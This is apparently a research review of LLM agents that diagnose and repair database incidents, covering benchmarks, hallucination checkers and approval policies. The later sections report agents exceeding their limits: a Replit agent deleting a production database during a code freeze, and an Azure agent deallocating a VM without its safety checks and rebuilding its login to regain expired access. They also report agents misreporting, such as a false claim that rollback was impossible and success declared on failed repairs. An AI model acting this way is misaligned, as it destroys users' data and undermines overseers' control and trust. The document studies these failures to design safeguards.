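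EoG examines the database a second time, now with traffic figures. Requests are 30% above normal, so the model changes the database's label to "symptom" and the program passes the change to the processing service. Traffic is up by 25% at the processing service and by 20% at the gateway. EoG then reaches the frontend, where the logs show the sale. The program marks a component as undecided if its label changes too many times, which prevents an endless loop in which two components are each blamed for the other's problem.

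Jha and colleagues ran EoG and an ordinary loop three times on each of 35 incidents. The scores below, out of 100, measure how accurately each system named the faulty components in a majority of its runs.

| Model | Ordinary loop | EoG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

The sevenfold improvement that Jha and colleagues report is the average of the four ratios in this table, and it is large mainly because of the very low scores in the first two rows. For the model that already did well in an ordinary loop, the score rose by about a quarter. Newer models may need even less direction.

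Most of the gain came from the program's control of the search. EoG with GPT-5.1 found 88.6% of the root causes in a majority of runs, and 82.9% without the messages between components, a difference equal to about two of the 35 incidents. Weaker models gained more from the messages, up to the equivalent of nine incidents. When the researchers described the whole procedure in a prompt and left the model to manage it, that share fell to 2.9% for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

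These results are about finding the right component, and EoG could still produce unsupported conclusions. If it finds no origin, its final prompt instructs the model to make "the most educated guess". EoG is designed to flag such an answer to the operator as uncertain, and an operator should insist on seeing that warning.

### Training an agent to choose better queries

Huawei's DBAgent leaves the model in charge of its loop but trains it to investigate well. Chen and colleagues had the model attempt each recorded incident several times and reinforced the attempts that earned more than the group's average. The total reward has four parts:

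| Reward | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.2 | Valid turns, with a note before each tool call and a tool that exists |
| Tool | 0.1 | Making the calls it planned, and no others |
| Answer | 0.5 | The right cause and an acceptable remedy |
| Stepwise | 0.2 | Observations that reduce uncertainty about the cause |

For the stepwise reward, a statistical model trained on old tickets estimates the probability of each possible cause before and after each observation. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all causes are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

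reward = max(0, entropy before − entropy after) / log(number of causes)

Suppose four causes are equally likely, and reading the list of open transactions rules out two of them. Entropy halves from log 4 to log 2, so the query scores 0.5. A query that leaves all four equally likely scores 0.

Rewarding queries that reduce entropy over the possible causes teaches the agent to ask questions that distinguish between them. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that old tickets make common causes look more probable, so the reward may favour queries that confirm those causes. Also, an observation that rightly casts doubt on the leading hypothesis increases the entropy and receives no reward at that step, even though it may be the most valuable result of the investigation.

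Chen and colleagues describe a sharp fall in hallucination during training but don't give the starting rate. Versions of the agent with less training, or with part of the reward removed, give a better idea of what helped:

| Version | Hard incidents solved | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model in a loop, untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained only to imitate 1,800 expert investigations | 18% | 10% |
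| Full training without the stepwise reward | 45% | 7% |
| Full training without the tool reward | 63% | 6% |
| Full training | 68% | 5% |

Repeated querying was not enough to prevent hallucination. The untrained model worked in a similar loop with the same tools and still hallucinated in about one in five investigations. Imitation training halved that rate but barely improved the diagnoses. Training with the stepwise reward raised success on hard incidents by 23 points but lowered the hallucination rate by only two points. Learning which query to make and learning not to fabricate seem to be partly separate skills.

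None of the four rewards directly measures whether evidence supports the claims in the final report. The format reward penalises calls to tools that don't exist, and the judge counts invented tools as hallucinations, so some of the fall in hallucinations may come only from the model learning which tools exist.

### DiagDBench: repairs on live databases

*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of interactive database agents. It has 454 test cases, 236 on PostgreSQL and 218 on MySQL, and each runs in its own container with a live database that the agent can inspect and change. Language models generated the faults from administrators' manuals and real incident records. The researchers then chose 600 cases, favouring those in which an agent running on OpenAI's older o3 model had left the worst slowdown. A database administrator with five years' experience reviewed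 them, and 454 remained after the review and repairs to some cases. The scores therefore apply to incidents chosen for their difficulty.

For each case, the benchmark times a set of queries on the healthy database, introduces the fault, runs the agent's repair script and times the queries again. The agent may also submit a faster version of the queries, provided that it does the same work. If r is the time after repair divided by the normal time, the repair score R is:

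- 80 − 10(r − 1) if r is at least 1 but less than 8
- 80 + 20(1 − r) if r is at least 0.2 but less than 1
- 100 if r is less than 0.2
- 0 if the queries fail, take at least eight times as long as normal, or no longer do the same work

A language model also scores the written diagnosis from 0 to 100 on four criteria, which combine into D:

D = 0.45 × cause + 0.25 × evidence + 0.20 × remedy + 0.10 × safety

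Total = 0.70 × R + 0.30 × D

Suppose the queries normally take 60 seconds but take 90 after the repair. Then r is 1.5 and R is 75. If the diagnosis scores 70, the total is 73.5.

Operational safety, meaning that the agent doesn't endanger unrelated data or work, makes up only 3% of the total (0.10 × 0.30), so an agent could score zero for safety and still get 97 out of 100. Reasoning from evidence makes up 7.5%. The total also doesn't measure the share of incidents an agent fixed, since a repair that exactly restores normal speed earns 56 points even if the diagnosis is worthless.

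| Agent | Model | PostgreSQL | MySQL | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think–act–observe loop | GPT-6 Astra | 56.81 | 55.61 | 56.24 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 53.62 | 51.22 | 52.44 |
| Think–act–observe loop | Qwen3.8 Max | 43.64 | 46.31 | 44.92 |
| DBAIOps | GPT-6 Astra | 23.27 | 11.03 | 20.55 |
| D-Bot | GPT-6 Astra | 20.09 | Not supported | 20.09 |

Three other models in the same loop scored about 43. DBAIOps' overall score doesn't match the average of its other two scores, which would be 17.4 over all 454 cases. Perhaps some MySQL cases are missing from the overall score.

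### Knowledge without feedback

GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high in a simple loop as in either of the two systems built for databases, D-Bot and DBAIOps. The loop allowed up to 20 steps, and the agent could see the result of its command after each one. D-Bot searched through possible causes using 12 snapshots of monitoring data. DBAIOps received a single snapshot and material from a knowledge base, then wrote its report without checking the database again. Neither system could try a repair and check whether it had worked.

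But the comparison puts both systems at a disadvantage. They were built to write reports, so Zhao and colleagues had a separate language model turn each report into a repair script. A correct recommendation to "add an index" could fail because the script named the wrong column, with no later step to correct it. Since 70% of the score depends on the repair, a system with perfect reports and no working repairs would score only 30. Scores of around 20 are therefore compatible with fairly good diagnoses. DBAIOps also ran in a question-answering mode, which may not have used the search through live metrics that its developers credit for its accuracy.

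The results show that a strong model with database knowledge rarely produces a working repair in one attempt without feedback. Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by restricting the simple loop to the same snapshots and single script as D-Bot, or by letting D-Bot run and revise its script.

### Partial repairs

Even with feedback, agents often stopped too soon. Zhao and colleagues classified the cases in which the repair failed or left the queries more than 20% slower than normal. With GPT-6 Astra, a slowdown remained after an otherwise valid repair in 56.2% of these cases in the simple loop and 52.8% in Codex. In those cases, the agents had dealt with the main cause but had not properly checked overall performance, which their instructions asked them to improve. For most of the agents, failed or timed-out queries were the most common or second most common problem. Some agents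 also resolved the fault but failed the case because they rewrote the queries in a way that changed what the queries did.

An agent can see the right evidence and still not change its approach, as happened in one PostgreSQL case. An uncommitted transaction was blocking a change to a table's structure, and other queries were queuing behind it. Four clients were also repeatedly sending bulk updates, and eight were running heavy analyses under restrictive database settings. Over ten steps, GPT-6 Astra inspected the locks, ended sessions and refreshed the database's statistics, which helped a little. It noticed the recurring updates, but spent four steps diagnosing individual sessions and ending connections that the clients kept replacing.

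Each new connection was evidence that something upstream was still submitting work. A human administrator who reviewed the case wrote that the agent should have traced the updates to their source and checked the database settings when the slowdown persisted. The administrator also objected to ending active sessions without consulting the people whose work was running in them.

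## Can an automatic checker catch unsupported claims before anyone acts on them?

An automatic checker reads the agent's report before the engineer does and holds it back if its claims lack support. The checker is usually a second language model, so it also makes mistakes. Huawei runs one in production but has not published its error rate. The most useful public measurements come from agents doing other kinds of work. In one of these measurements, the checker caught 92% of the runs that contained a hallucination but also flagged half of the runs that did not.

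### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-by-claim checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the report into claims that each say one thing. "The transaction ran for 40 minutes because the index was missing" becomes two claims, since the agent may have observed the first half and guessed the second.
2. It links each claim to the query result that the claim rests on.
3. It labels the claim according to whether that result supports it, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.
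4. It releases the report, has a model rewrite it, sends the agent back for more evidence, or passes the incident to a human.

An ordinary program can confirm that the agent ran the query it cites, that the query returned rows, and that a claim such as "below 60%" matches the reading. But deciding whether a query plan supports a claim about a missing index takes judgement, so developers usually leave that to an LLM judge.

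A rewrite is appropriate when the evidence is sound but the wording overstates it. It takes one more model call, whereas Kamelhar estimates that a new investigation typically costs ten to a hundred times as much. But rewriting a claim can't establish whether the table has an index.

### The GSAR score

Kamelhar's method, GSAR, turns the labels into a score that decides what happens next. The judge reads the report and the raw tool output, then puts each claim in one of four classes:

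| Class | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The evidence supports the claim | Raises it |
| Ungrounded | The evidence does not support the claim | Lowers it |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with the claim | Lowers it, by default half as much |
| Complementary | The claim offers a valid alternative that neither repeats nor conflicts with the others | Raises it |

Each claim also has a weight that depends on its type of evidence. By default, a direct match with tool output has a weight of 1.00, a specific figure 0.95, a complementary finding 0.85, negative evidence (something the agent looked for and did not find) 0.70, and an inference 0.60. The score is:

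S = (G + C) / (G + C + U + p × X)

Here G, C, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, complementary, ungrounded and contradicted claims, and p is the contradiction penalty (0.5 by default). GSAR releases a report that scores 0.80 or more, rewrites one that scores from 0.65 up to 0.80, and reinvestigates if the score is below 0.65 or the judge declines to give a verdict. After two reinvestigations, GSAR stops and marks the report as degraded. Kamelhar recommends showing such a report with a warning, though an operator could send the incident to a human instead.

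### Scoring the `batch_id` report

Three of the five claims in the report on the `batch_id` incident were accurate readings. Another was that no session was waiting for a lock, when 14 were. In the last, the agent blamed a missing index without looking at the table. If the four claims about observations each have a weight of 1, the inference about the index has a weight of 0.6, and the penalty for the false claim is 0.5, the score is 3 / (3 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 3/4.1, or 0.73, so GSAR rewrites the report.

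Several changes would get it released:

| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the contradiction penalty to zero | 3/3.6 | 0.83 |
| Delete the false claim about locks | 3/3.6 | 0.83 |
| Correct the claim to say that 14 sessions are waiting | 4/4.6 | 0.87 |
| Add two more accurate readings | 5/6.1 | 0.82 |
| Add two complementary alternatives | 4.7/5.8 | 0.81 |
| Set the weight of inferences to zero | 3/3.5 | 0.86 |

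Only the correction gives the engineer the missing information, yet it scores just 0.04 more than the deletion. Kamelhar argues that keeping contradicted claims in the formula stops a writer from raising the score by leaving them out. That safeguard works only while the claims remain in the report. GSAR's rewriting step can remove them, and in Kamelhar's worked example the recommended rewrite "drops or softens" the contradicted claim. A similar rewrite of the `batch_id` report would hide the 14 waiting sessions from the engineer.

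To catch such omissions, a checker would also have to start from each abnormal query result and look for it in the report. It could also keep the first draft's list of claims, so that a deleted claim still counts until the agent has dealt with the evidence against it.

All six versions still contain the unsupported conclusion about the index. Because the score is an average, accurate but minor readings can outweigh the one claim the operator will act on. An operator could avoid this with a separate rule that holds back any report whose conclusion lacks support, whatever its score.

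In the last row of the table, the guess about the index doesn't lower the score, because an ungrounded inference with no weight has no effect on it. Kamelhar suggests that strictly regulated users push the weight of inferences towards zero to force the agent to rely on observations, but doing so also reduces the penalty for ungrounded inferences.

The simplified weights make little difference to the result. Under the default weights, the two readings with figures would probably weigh 0.95 each, and the denial about locks would weigh 0.70 as negative evidence. The score would be 2.9/3.85, or 0.75, which still leads to a rewrite. Deleting the denial would again raise it to 0.83. Kamelhar's five-claim example, about a processor at 97%, scores 0.757.

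### Four judges and an encyclopedia

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of short claims that people have checked against Wikipedia. The tests involved no incidents or telemetry, and no human graded the results. The tests are therefore better evidence about the formula than about how well GSAR would screen a database diagnosis.

The test closest to an incident report used summaries of several sentences. A model wrote one for each of 200 claims, with instructions to include at least one confident statement that went beyond the evidence. Four judges then labelled the same kind of material:

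| Judge | Released | Rewritten | Reinvestigated | Refuted claims labelled as contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 31% |

The writer was supposed to put an overreach in every summary, but GSAR released two thirds of them with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 12% with Opus. A threshold of 0.80 therefore means little until the operator calibrates it for the judge in use, and it may need recalibrating when the model changes.

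The low figures in the last column look worse than they are, because a judge may have labelled a refuted claim as ungrounded, which lowers the score more than labelling it refuted. Setting the penalty to zero released between 11 and 29 more summaries, depending on the judge. That confirms what the formula implies, but it doesn't show that the judges are good at finding contradictions.

The complementary class is a bigger worry for an operator. In a test on 200 single claims, Opus put 44% of the claims that Wikipedia could neither confirm nor refute into this class, which counted them in the report's favour. GSAR released 100 of the 200 claims, but only 18 when Kamelhar treated complementary claims as ungrounded. For someone about to change a production database, the class looks more like a way for speculation to pass, although Kamelhar presents this result as evidence for it. The 44% share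 fell to 2.6% in a later run on 1,000 claims, so the judge's use of the class may also be unstable.

Kamelhar also had Opus grade 50 of the deliberately flawed summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The correlation between Opus's grades and the GSAR scores was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.02, so a high score did not indicate a more faithful summary. One reason was that GPT-5.4 often accepted "the passages do not mention X" as grounded. The equivalent in an incident would be accepting an empty query result as proof of absence.

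A checker can also stop working without anyone noticing. During the larger study, an authentication change made four runs fall back to a simple rule-based judge. The runs' matching results would have looked like agreement between models if Kamelhar hadn't audited the output.

### How well do judges catch agents' errors?

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. The reviewers worked without seeing the judge's verdicts. In one run, an anomaly-detection tool returned nothing for a chiller's water flow, and the agent reported that it had found anomalies. Their published rates imply these counts for the 224 runs with complete labels:

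| | Judge flagged the run | Judge passed the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers found a hallucination** | 141 | 12 |
| **Reviewers found none** | 36 | 35 |

The automatic judge caught 92% of the bad runs but also flagged 51% of the good ones. Its agreement with the correct labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46. The judge's usefulness depends on how common bad runs are, and they made up 68% of this dataset.

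Suppose only 100 of 1,000 incident reports contain a hallucination and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would flag about 92 of the bad reports and 456 of the good ones, so only 17% of its warnings would be right, and engineers might soon ignore them. Its approvals would be more reliable, since fewer than 2% of the reports it passed would be bad. But Badave and colleagues gave their judge the expected answer to each task, which a checker in production would not have.

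The judge was also poor at detecting some types of error. It caught only 3 of 17 cases in which an agent referred to something absent from the earlier steps, such as a result it had never received. A program that looks up each cited result in the log should catch many of these cases more reliably.

To send an agent back for better evidence, a checker must also identify where the investigation went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 693 agent runs in areas such as science, mathematics and tool use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the step responsible in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs. For errors in tool use, five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more, which is discouraging for long database investigations. However, the study excluded runs on which four LLM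 judges fully agreed, so the rest were probably harder than usual. It also counted a run as hallucinated only if the final answer was wrong, so runs that reached the right answer by a lucky guess counted as sound.

LLM judges do better on narrower tasks. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), the judges assessed one action at a time, at points chosen because hallucination was likely. Every judge tested was more than 75% accurate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89.5% of the hallucinated actions.

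The measurement closest to incident work looks even better, but it is small. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the cloud diagnoses that the GPT-5 judge had labelled, and the study reports a kappa of 0.92. That single figure doesn't show how often the judge missed fabricated evidence.

### DBAgent's audit and the option to stop

Huawei's DBAgent has a separate audit module that reads the full log of an investigation before database administrators see the report. The module is a language model with a fixed set of criteria. It checks whether tool results or knowledge-base entries support each root-cause claim and remedy, flags missing evidence, and marks low-confidence or high-risk cases for human review.

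Chen and colleagues don't report how many unsupported claims the audit module misses or how many sound ones it wrongly flags. Hallucination accounts for 9% of DBAgent's production failures, and the hallucination rate in the offline tests was 5%, but neither figure measures the audit's errors.

Because the audit accepts knowledge-base entries as support, it may also approve a report that faithfully repeats outdated advice.

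DBAgent issues an "insufficient evidence" report and hands the incident to a human when the evidence it retrieved conflicts with its verification checks. Engineers periodically review failed and escalated cases, and lessons from these cases enter the knowledge base only after a human approves them.

This option helps only if the agent recognises when to use it, which current models often don't. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models evidence from investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The models could request more evidence, then had to close the case or explain what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined.

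Training can make a model more cautious, but it can also make the model too reluctant to close cases. Bi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on examples of careful investigations, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. The trained model left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open, but it closed only 44.9% of the cases it should have closed. An operator using it would get fewer false diagnoses but many more escalations. A second round of training, which rewarded correct decisions about closing, raised the share of cases correctly closed to 81.2% but lowered the share correctly left open to 85.4%. The researchers excluded the dataset's server incidents from these results because a language model had labeled which of those should close.

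They also removed the evidence on which a conclusion rested and compared the effect with removing the same number of other items. Removing the key evidence lowered the share of cases that Gemini closed by only 7 points more than removing other items did. The difference was 26 points for the small model after its first round of training. An operator could test a database agent in the same way, by replaying the `batch_id` incident without the query plan or the table's schema and checking whether the agent still blames the index, which would mean it is guessing.

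### Errors that survive the check

A judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, it could easily repeat the human expert's mistake in the `batch_id` ticket of taking low processor usage as ruling out resource exhaustion. Kamelhar recommends using different models as writer and judge. This should help with mistakes specific to one model, but less with mistakes that models share, such as the telemetry misreadings that Kim and colleagues found in all five of their models.

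A program that only checks whether a citation exists can approve a claim that the citation doesn't support. It would have done so in one of Bi and colleagues' cases, about a small aircraft that hit trees after take-off. An untrained model cited a compression test as proof of engine failure and closed the case. The test was real and had found a weak cylinder, but someone ran it without oversight after the accident, and the official finding left the cause of the power loss undetermined.

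A diagnosis can also be wrong when every claim in it is grounded. Suppose the agent does read the schema and the query plan, and confirms that `batch_id` has no index and that the database scans the whole table. The index may have been missing for years without trouble, and the incident may have happened because that evening's batch was ten times the usual size. The checker would find support for both observations and might well accept the claim that the missing index caused the incident, because the log contains no evidence that the batch was responsible.

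A list of the evidence the agent failed to get would at least show the engineer where to look. The ARGUS agent built by Senja and colleagues labels each piece of evidence by source, such as a tool result or a similar past incident, and counts the tool calls that succeeded, failed or never ran. But the engineer has to open a collapsed block to see these counts, and they don't show which successful calls returned no data.

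## How reliable must an agent be before operators apply its fixes?

Huawei's DBAgent can recommend a fix for a production database, but it can't apply one. Chen and colleagues gave the agent only tools that read data, and limited which tools it can call and how often. Rules tag risky recommendations. A person must approve, through the normal change process, any recommendation that would change a setting, table or resource limit, or end a user's session.

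### DBAgent in production

From February to June 2025, DBAgent answered questions about Huawei's internal business software. More than 30 departments used it, and the number of consultation tickets that people had to handle fell by 60%. From July to September, it diagnosed faults in more than 15 database clusters at a large Chinese bank, where the average handling time fell by 87%.

Chen and colleagues don't describe a comparison group, so other changes at the bank may explain part of the time savings. They also don't report how many recommended fixes the administrators approved, or how many of those worked. Still, the bank saved time while requiring human approval for every risky change.

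They also classified the failures during deployment:

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge base | 19% |
| Rare faults | 17% |
| Too much telemetry | 13% |
| Search missed the right entry | 12% |
| Insufficient evidence | 11% |
| Hallucination by the model | 9% |
| Other | 19% |

Hallucination accounted for 9% of the failed diagnoses, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many diagnoses failed. If one in ten did, hallucination would have caused failures in 0.9% of all diagnoses. Eliminating it would leave the other 91% of failures.

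### SuperDRI uses the engineer's permissions

Microsoft's SuperDRI runs every tool call with the permissions of the engineer who asked for help, so it can't reach data or systems that the engineer can't. Its telemetry queries are read-only, and the engineer can edit them before they run. When a query fails for lack of permission, Zhu and colleagues let the agent request more permissions.

Giving an agent the permissions of the engineer using it limits how far a mistake can spread, but doesn't make mistakes less likely. If a senior engineer can restart a production service, the agent could restart it for a bad reason, unless a separate rule limits the agent to read-only access.

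### What the cloud providers allow without approval

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud each offer customers an agent that investigates incidents. Google also runs one called AI Operator on its own services, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE*. These were the rules in late 2026:

| Agent | Acts without approval | Needs approval | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
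| AWS Ops Agent | Investigations | Every change | Deletions, even with approval |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Reads, emails, chat messages | Changes to Azure infrastructure | Delete commands and access to stored keys |
| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode | Reads, and changes within its permissions | Use of permissions it lacks | The same as in Review mode |
| Gemini Cloud Assist investigations | Reads within the user's permissions | Not applicable | All changes to data |
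| Google's AI Operator | Fixes for minor incidents | Critical operations | Actions outside its safe limits |

AWS's agent shows the customer the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it before the customer approves it. According to AWS's *Document history*, the company documented this behaviour in August 2026. On 2 December it added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back.

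The AWS policy that permits these changes, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), covers almost every service except those that manage identities and accounts. AWS treats the policy as the maximum set of permissions and issues temporary credentials for only the operation that the customer has approved.

An agent can also apply only the types of change its platform supports. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) cut off a managed database by deleting a firewall rule. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out because AWS didn't support that type of change. In a second test, Takayama approved a new network route, the agent added it, and the application recovered.

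Microsoft's defaults have become more permissive. In an earlier version of its *Run modes* page, incident plans started in Review mode, and no plan could have more autonomy than the agent's overall mode allowed, which was also Review by default. In the newer *Run Modes* page, incident plans start in Autonomous mode, and the overall mode applies only where nobody has set another. An operator who keeps the default could therefore get automatic changes in production, though Microsoft recommends Review there. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, new agents can only read until someone grants them write permission, so this requirement is a more dependable safeguard than the default mode.

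Gemini Cloud Assist is the most restricted product. It recommends fixes but never uses its access to change data, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations*.

Google gives its internal agent, AI Operator, more freedom. The agent sends each proposed action to a separate program, which confirms that an incident is open, does a dry run and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk looks high, the program withdraws the agent's permission to act automatically and refers the action to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often its fixes were wrong.

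### Two accidents in production

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent, which writes and runs code, to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change.

The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovering the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quoted a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, that lists database changes among those a rollback undoes, although the passage refers to the development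 environment.

If Lemkin had acted on what the agent told him, he could have made the loss permanent, for example by starting again and overwriting a recoverable copy. After a destructive mistake, an operator should treat the agent's account of the damage as an unsupported claim and test the backups directly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit the damage from an error, however accurate the agent is.

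The second case comes from Microsoft. In August 2026, the engineering manager Sanchit Mehta described several failures of Azure SRE Agent. In one, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which stops it and releases its hardware. The logging service went down after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but its memory included an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe, so it deallocated the machine anyway.

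Mehta doesn't date the accident or describe the damage, and the machine was not a database. But the agent made an error familiar from database work when it relied on a past incident instead of evidence about the current one. It also acted through a route that the approval policy didn't cover. A ban on delete commands wouldn't have stopped it, because deallocating a machine is a different command.

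### The break-even chance of error

Whether automatic action is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that applying a correct fix immediately saves B minutes compared with waiting for an engineer, and that applying a wrong one costs H minutes. If the chance of a wrong fix is p, automatic action gains (1 − p) × B on average and loses p × H. It pays only if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

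Rearranging gives the highest acceptable chance of error:

p < B / (B + H)

The costs below are illustrative:

| A right fix saves | A wrong fix costs | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | A 10-minute setback that the team can reverse | 20/30 = 67% |
| 20 minutes | A 40-minute batch job that has to run again | 20/60 = 33% |
| 20 minutes | A 600-minute restore from backup | 20/620 = 3.2% |

An agent that is wrong 10% of the time meets the first two limits but fails the third. Operators therefore need a separate limit for each type of action.

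The 67% limit looks lax because a failed attempt wastes so little time. It holds only if the team can reverse the change and the agent stops after one failure. Three failed attempts would waste half an hour, and an engineer would still have to find the cause.

Minutes are also a poor measure of some losses. A bank might accept a long outage more readily than a few missing payments. If it counted lost data as 10,000 minutes of outage, the limit would fall to 0.2%. It could also forbid the agent from taking any action that might lose data.

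### From hallucination rate to chance of error

Operators can't use a published hallucination rate as p, because whether a diagnosis is grounded doesn't determine whether it is correct, and even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful fix.

In its main test, DBAgent had a hallucination rate of 4.6% and solved 84.5% of the incidents. At those rates, 1,000 incidents would produce 46 investigations with fabricated content and 155 failures. Even if all 46 were among the failures, the judge would have flagged no fabrication in the other 109.

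The success rate doesn't give p either. For a rewritten query, Chen and colleagues' test requires that the agent identify the right cause and that the rewrite return the same result in no more time than the original, so a rewrite could pass without being any faster. For remedies that the test can't execute, it only compares the agent's recommendation with the expert's, and a matching recommendation could still fail on the live system.

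Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that 84% of an agent's fixes work and save 20 minutes each, 14% do nothing and waste 10 minutes, and 2% lead to a 600-minute restore. The average gain is 16.8 − 1.4 − 12 = 3.4 minutes per incident. If 13% do nothing and 3% lead to a restore, the average becomes a loss of 2.5 minutes. The success rate is 84% in both cases, so operators have to measure harmful fixes separately. A high benchmark total is not a substitute for this measurement, because safety may count for little of the total. In DIAGDBENCH, for example, operational safety makes up only 3% of the score.

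### How many trials are enough?

An agent that has made no errors in n independent trials may have been lucky. The 95% upper bound on its true error rate is roughly 3/n. This bound is the error rate p at which the chance of completing all n trials without an error, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%.

GraphMind's field study averaged about 16 conversations a week, which gives an idea of how long such trials would take:

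| Limit on p | Error-free trials needed | Time at 16 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3 | Less than a week |
| 3.2% | 92 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | About 300 | 19 weeks |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 3.6 years |

These times are optimistic because they hold only if every incident tests the action in question. If only one incident in ten needs a restart, 92 restart trials would take more than a year. A single error also raises the number of trials needed for the 3.2% limit from 92 to 146.

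Trials count as independent only if they could fail for different reasons. Ninety-two alarms from the same nightly batch job are closer to one trial than to 92. The sample should include the rare faults and missing telemetry that the agent will encounter in production.

Microsoft recommends watching an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching the types of action that people always approve to Autonomous. If an agent proposed one restart a day, four weeks would give 28 trials. With no errors in those trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 10%. That is enough evidence if a mistaken restart causes a minute of downtime, but far too little if it could lead to a restore. The count also measures only whether reviewers accepted the fixes, so the operator has to check what happened afterwards to learn whether the fixes were right.

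### Standards for different actions

Operators could sort an agent's actions by whether the team can undo them:

| | Read | Reversible change | Irreversible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | List open transactions | Add an index | End a session with uncommitted work |
| Approval | None | An engineer, until the agent passes its trials | Always an engineer |
| Before acting | Set limits on time, load and access | Do a dry run and test the rollback | Test the backup and consult the data's owner |
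| After acting | Record the query and raw result | Verify recovery, or roll back | Verify recovery and check for lost data |

Even reading from a database carries some risk, because a heavy query can slow one that is already under strain. PostgreSQL's diagnostic command `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement it examines, so using it on a `DELETE` removes the rows. Giving the agent a database account without write permission prevents the deletion.

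Reads can also leak data. Mehta's agent once had no tool for interpreting a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. In another case, it found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and saved it to memory.

The operator should enforce these limits outside the agent's reach. When the agent's GitHub access expired during a test, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. Microsoft has since moved the agent's tools into an isolated virtual machine, and a separate program adds credentials only when an approved request leaves that machine.

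In a shadow trial, the agent investigates a real incident and records the fix it would apply, while engineers handle the incident without seeing that fix. Google scores a fix as correct only if it matches the right action in full, so a proposal to "roll back" fails unless it names the right program and version.

The engineers' answers may also be wrong. Google's system suggests which mitigations the engineer has just applied, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but a busy engineer may accept a slightly wrong suggestion, and Google would then judge the agent against that wrong answer.

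If the agent and the engineer propose different fixes, a shadow trial can't show what the agent's fix would have done. The team can find out by restoring a copy of the database, replaying the traffic and applying the agent's fix to the copy.

A change counts as reversible only if the team has practised undoing it and knows how long that takes. A new index can be dropped with one command, but PostgreSQL's ordinary `CREATE INDEX` blocks writes to the table while it builds the index, so it can cause an outage before anyone thinks of reversing it. The `CONCURRENTLY` option lets writes continue, but the build takes longer.

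Some irreversible actions do little harm. Ending process 12845 in the `batch_id` incident discards 40 minutes of uncommitted work, which the application may be able to repeat. If the application's owner has marked the job as safe to rerun, the operator could reasonably let a well-tested agent end the process. The operator shouldn't let the agent decide whether the job is safe to rerun, because the agent may not know who depends on it.

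A program other than the agent should decide whether the fix worked, since agents in *Incident-Arena* declared success in 756 failed attempts while the service was still unhealthy. In the `batch_id` incident, the program would check that latency had returned to about 300 milliseconds under normal traffic and stayed there through the next batch. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after acting and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. A cleared alert is weaker evidence of recovery than normal latency through the next batch, since the alert may clear only because traffic has fallen.

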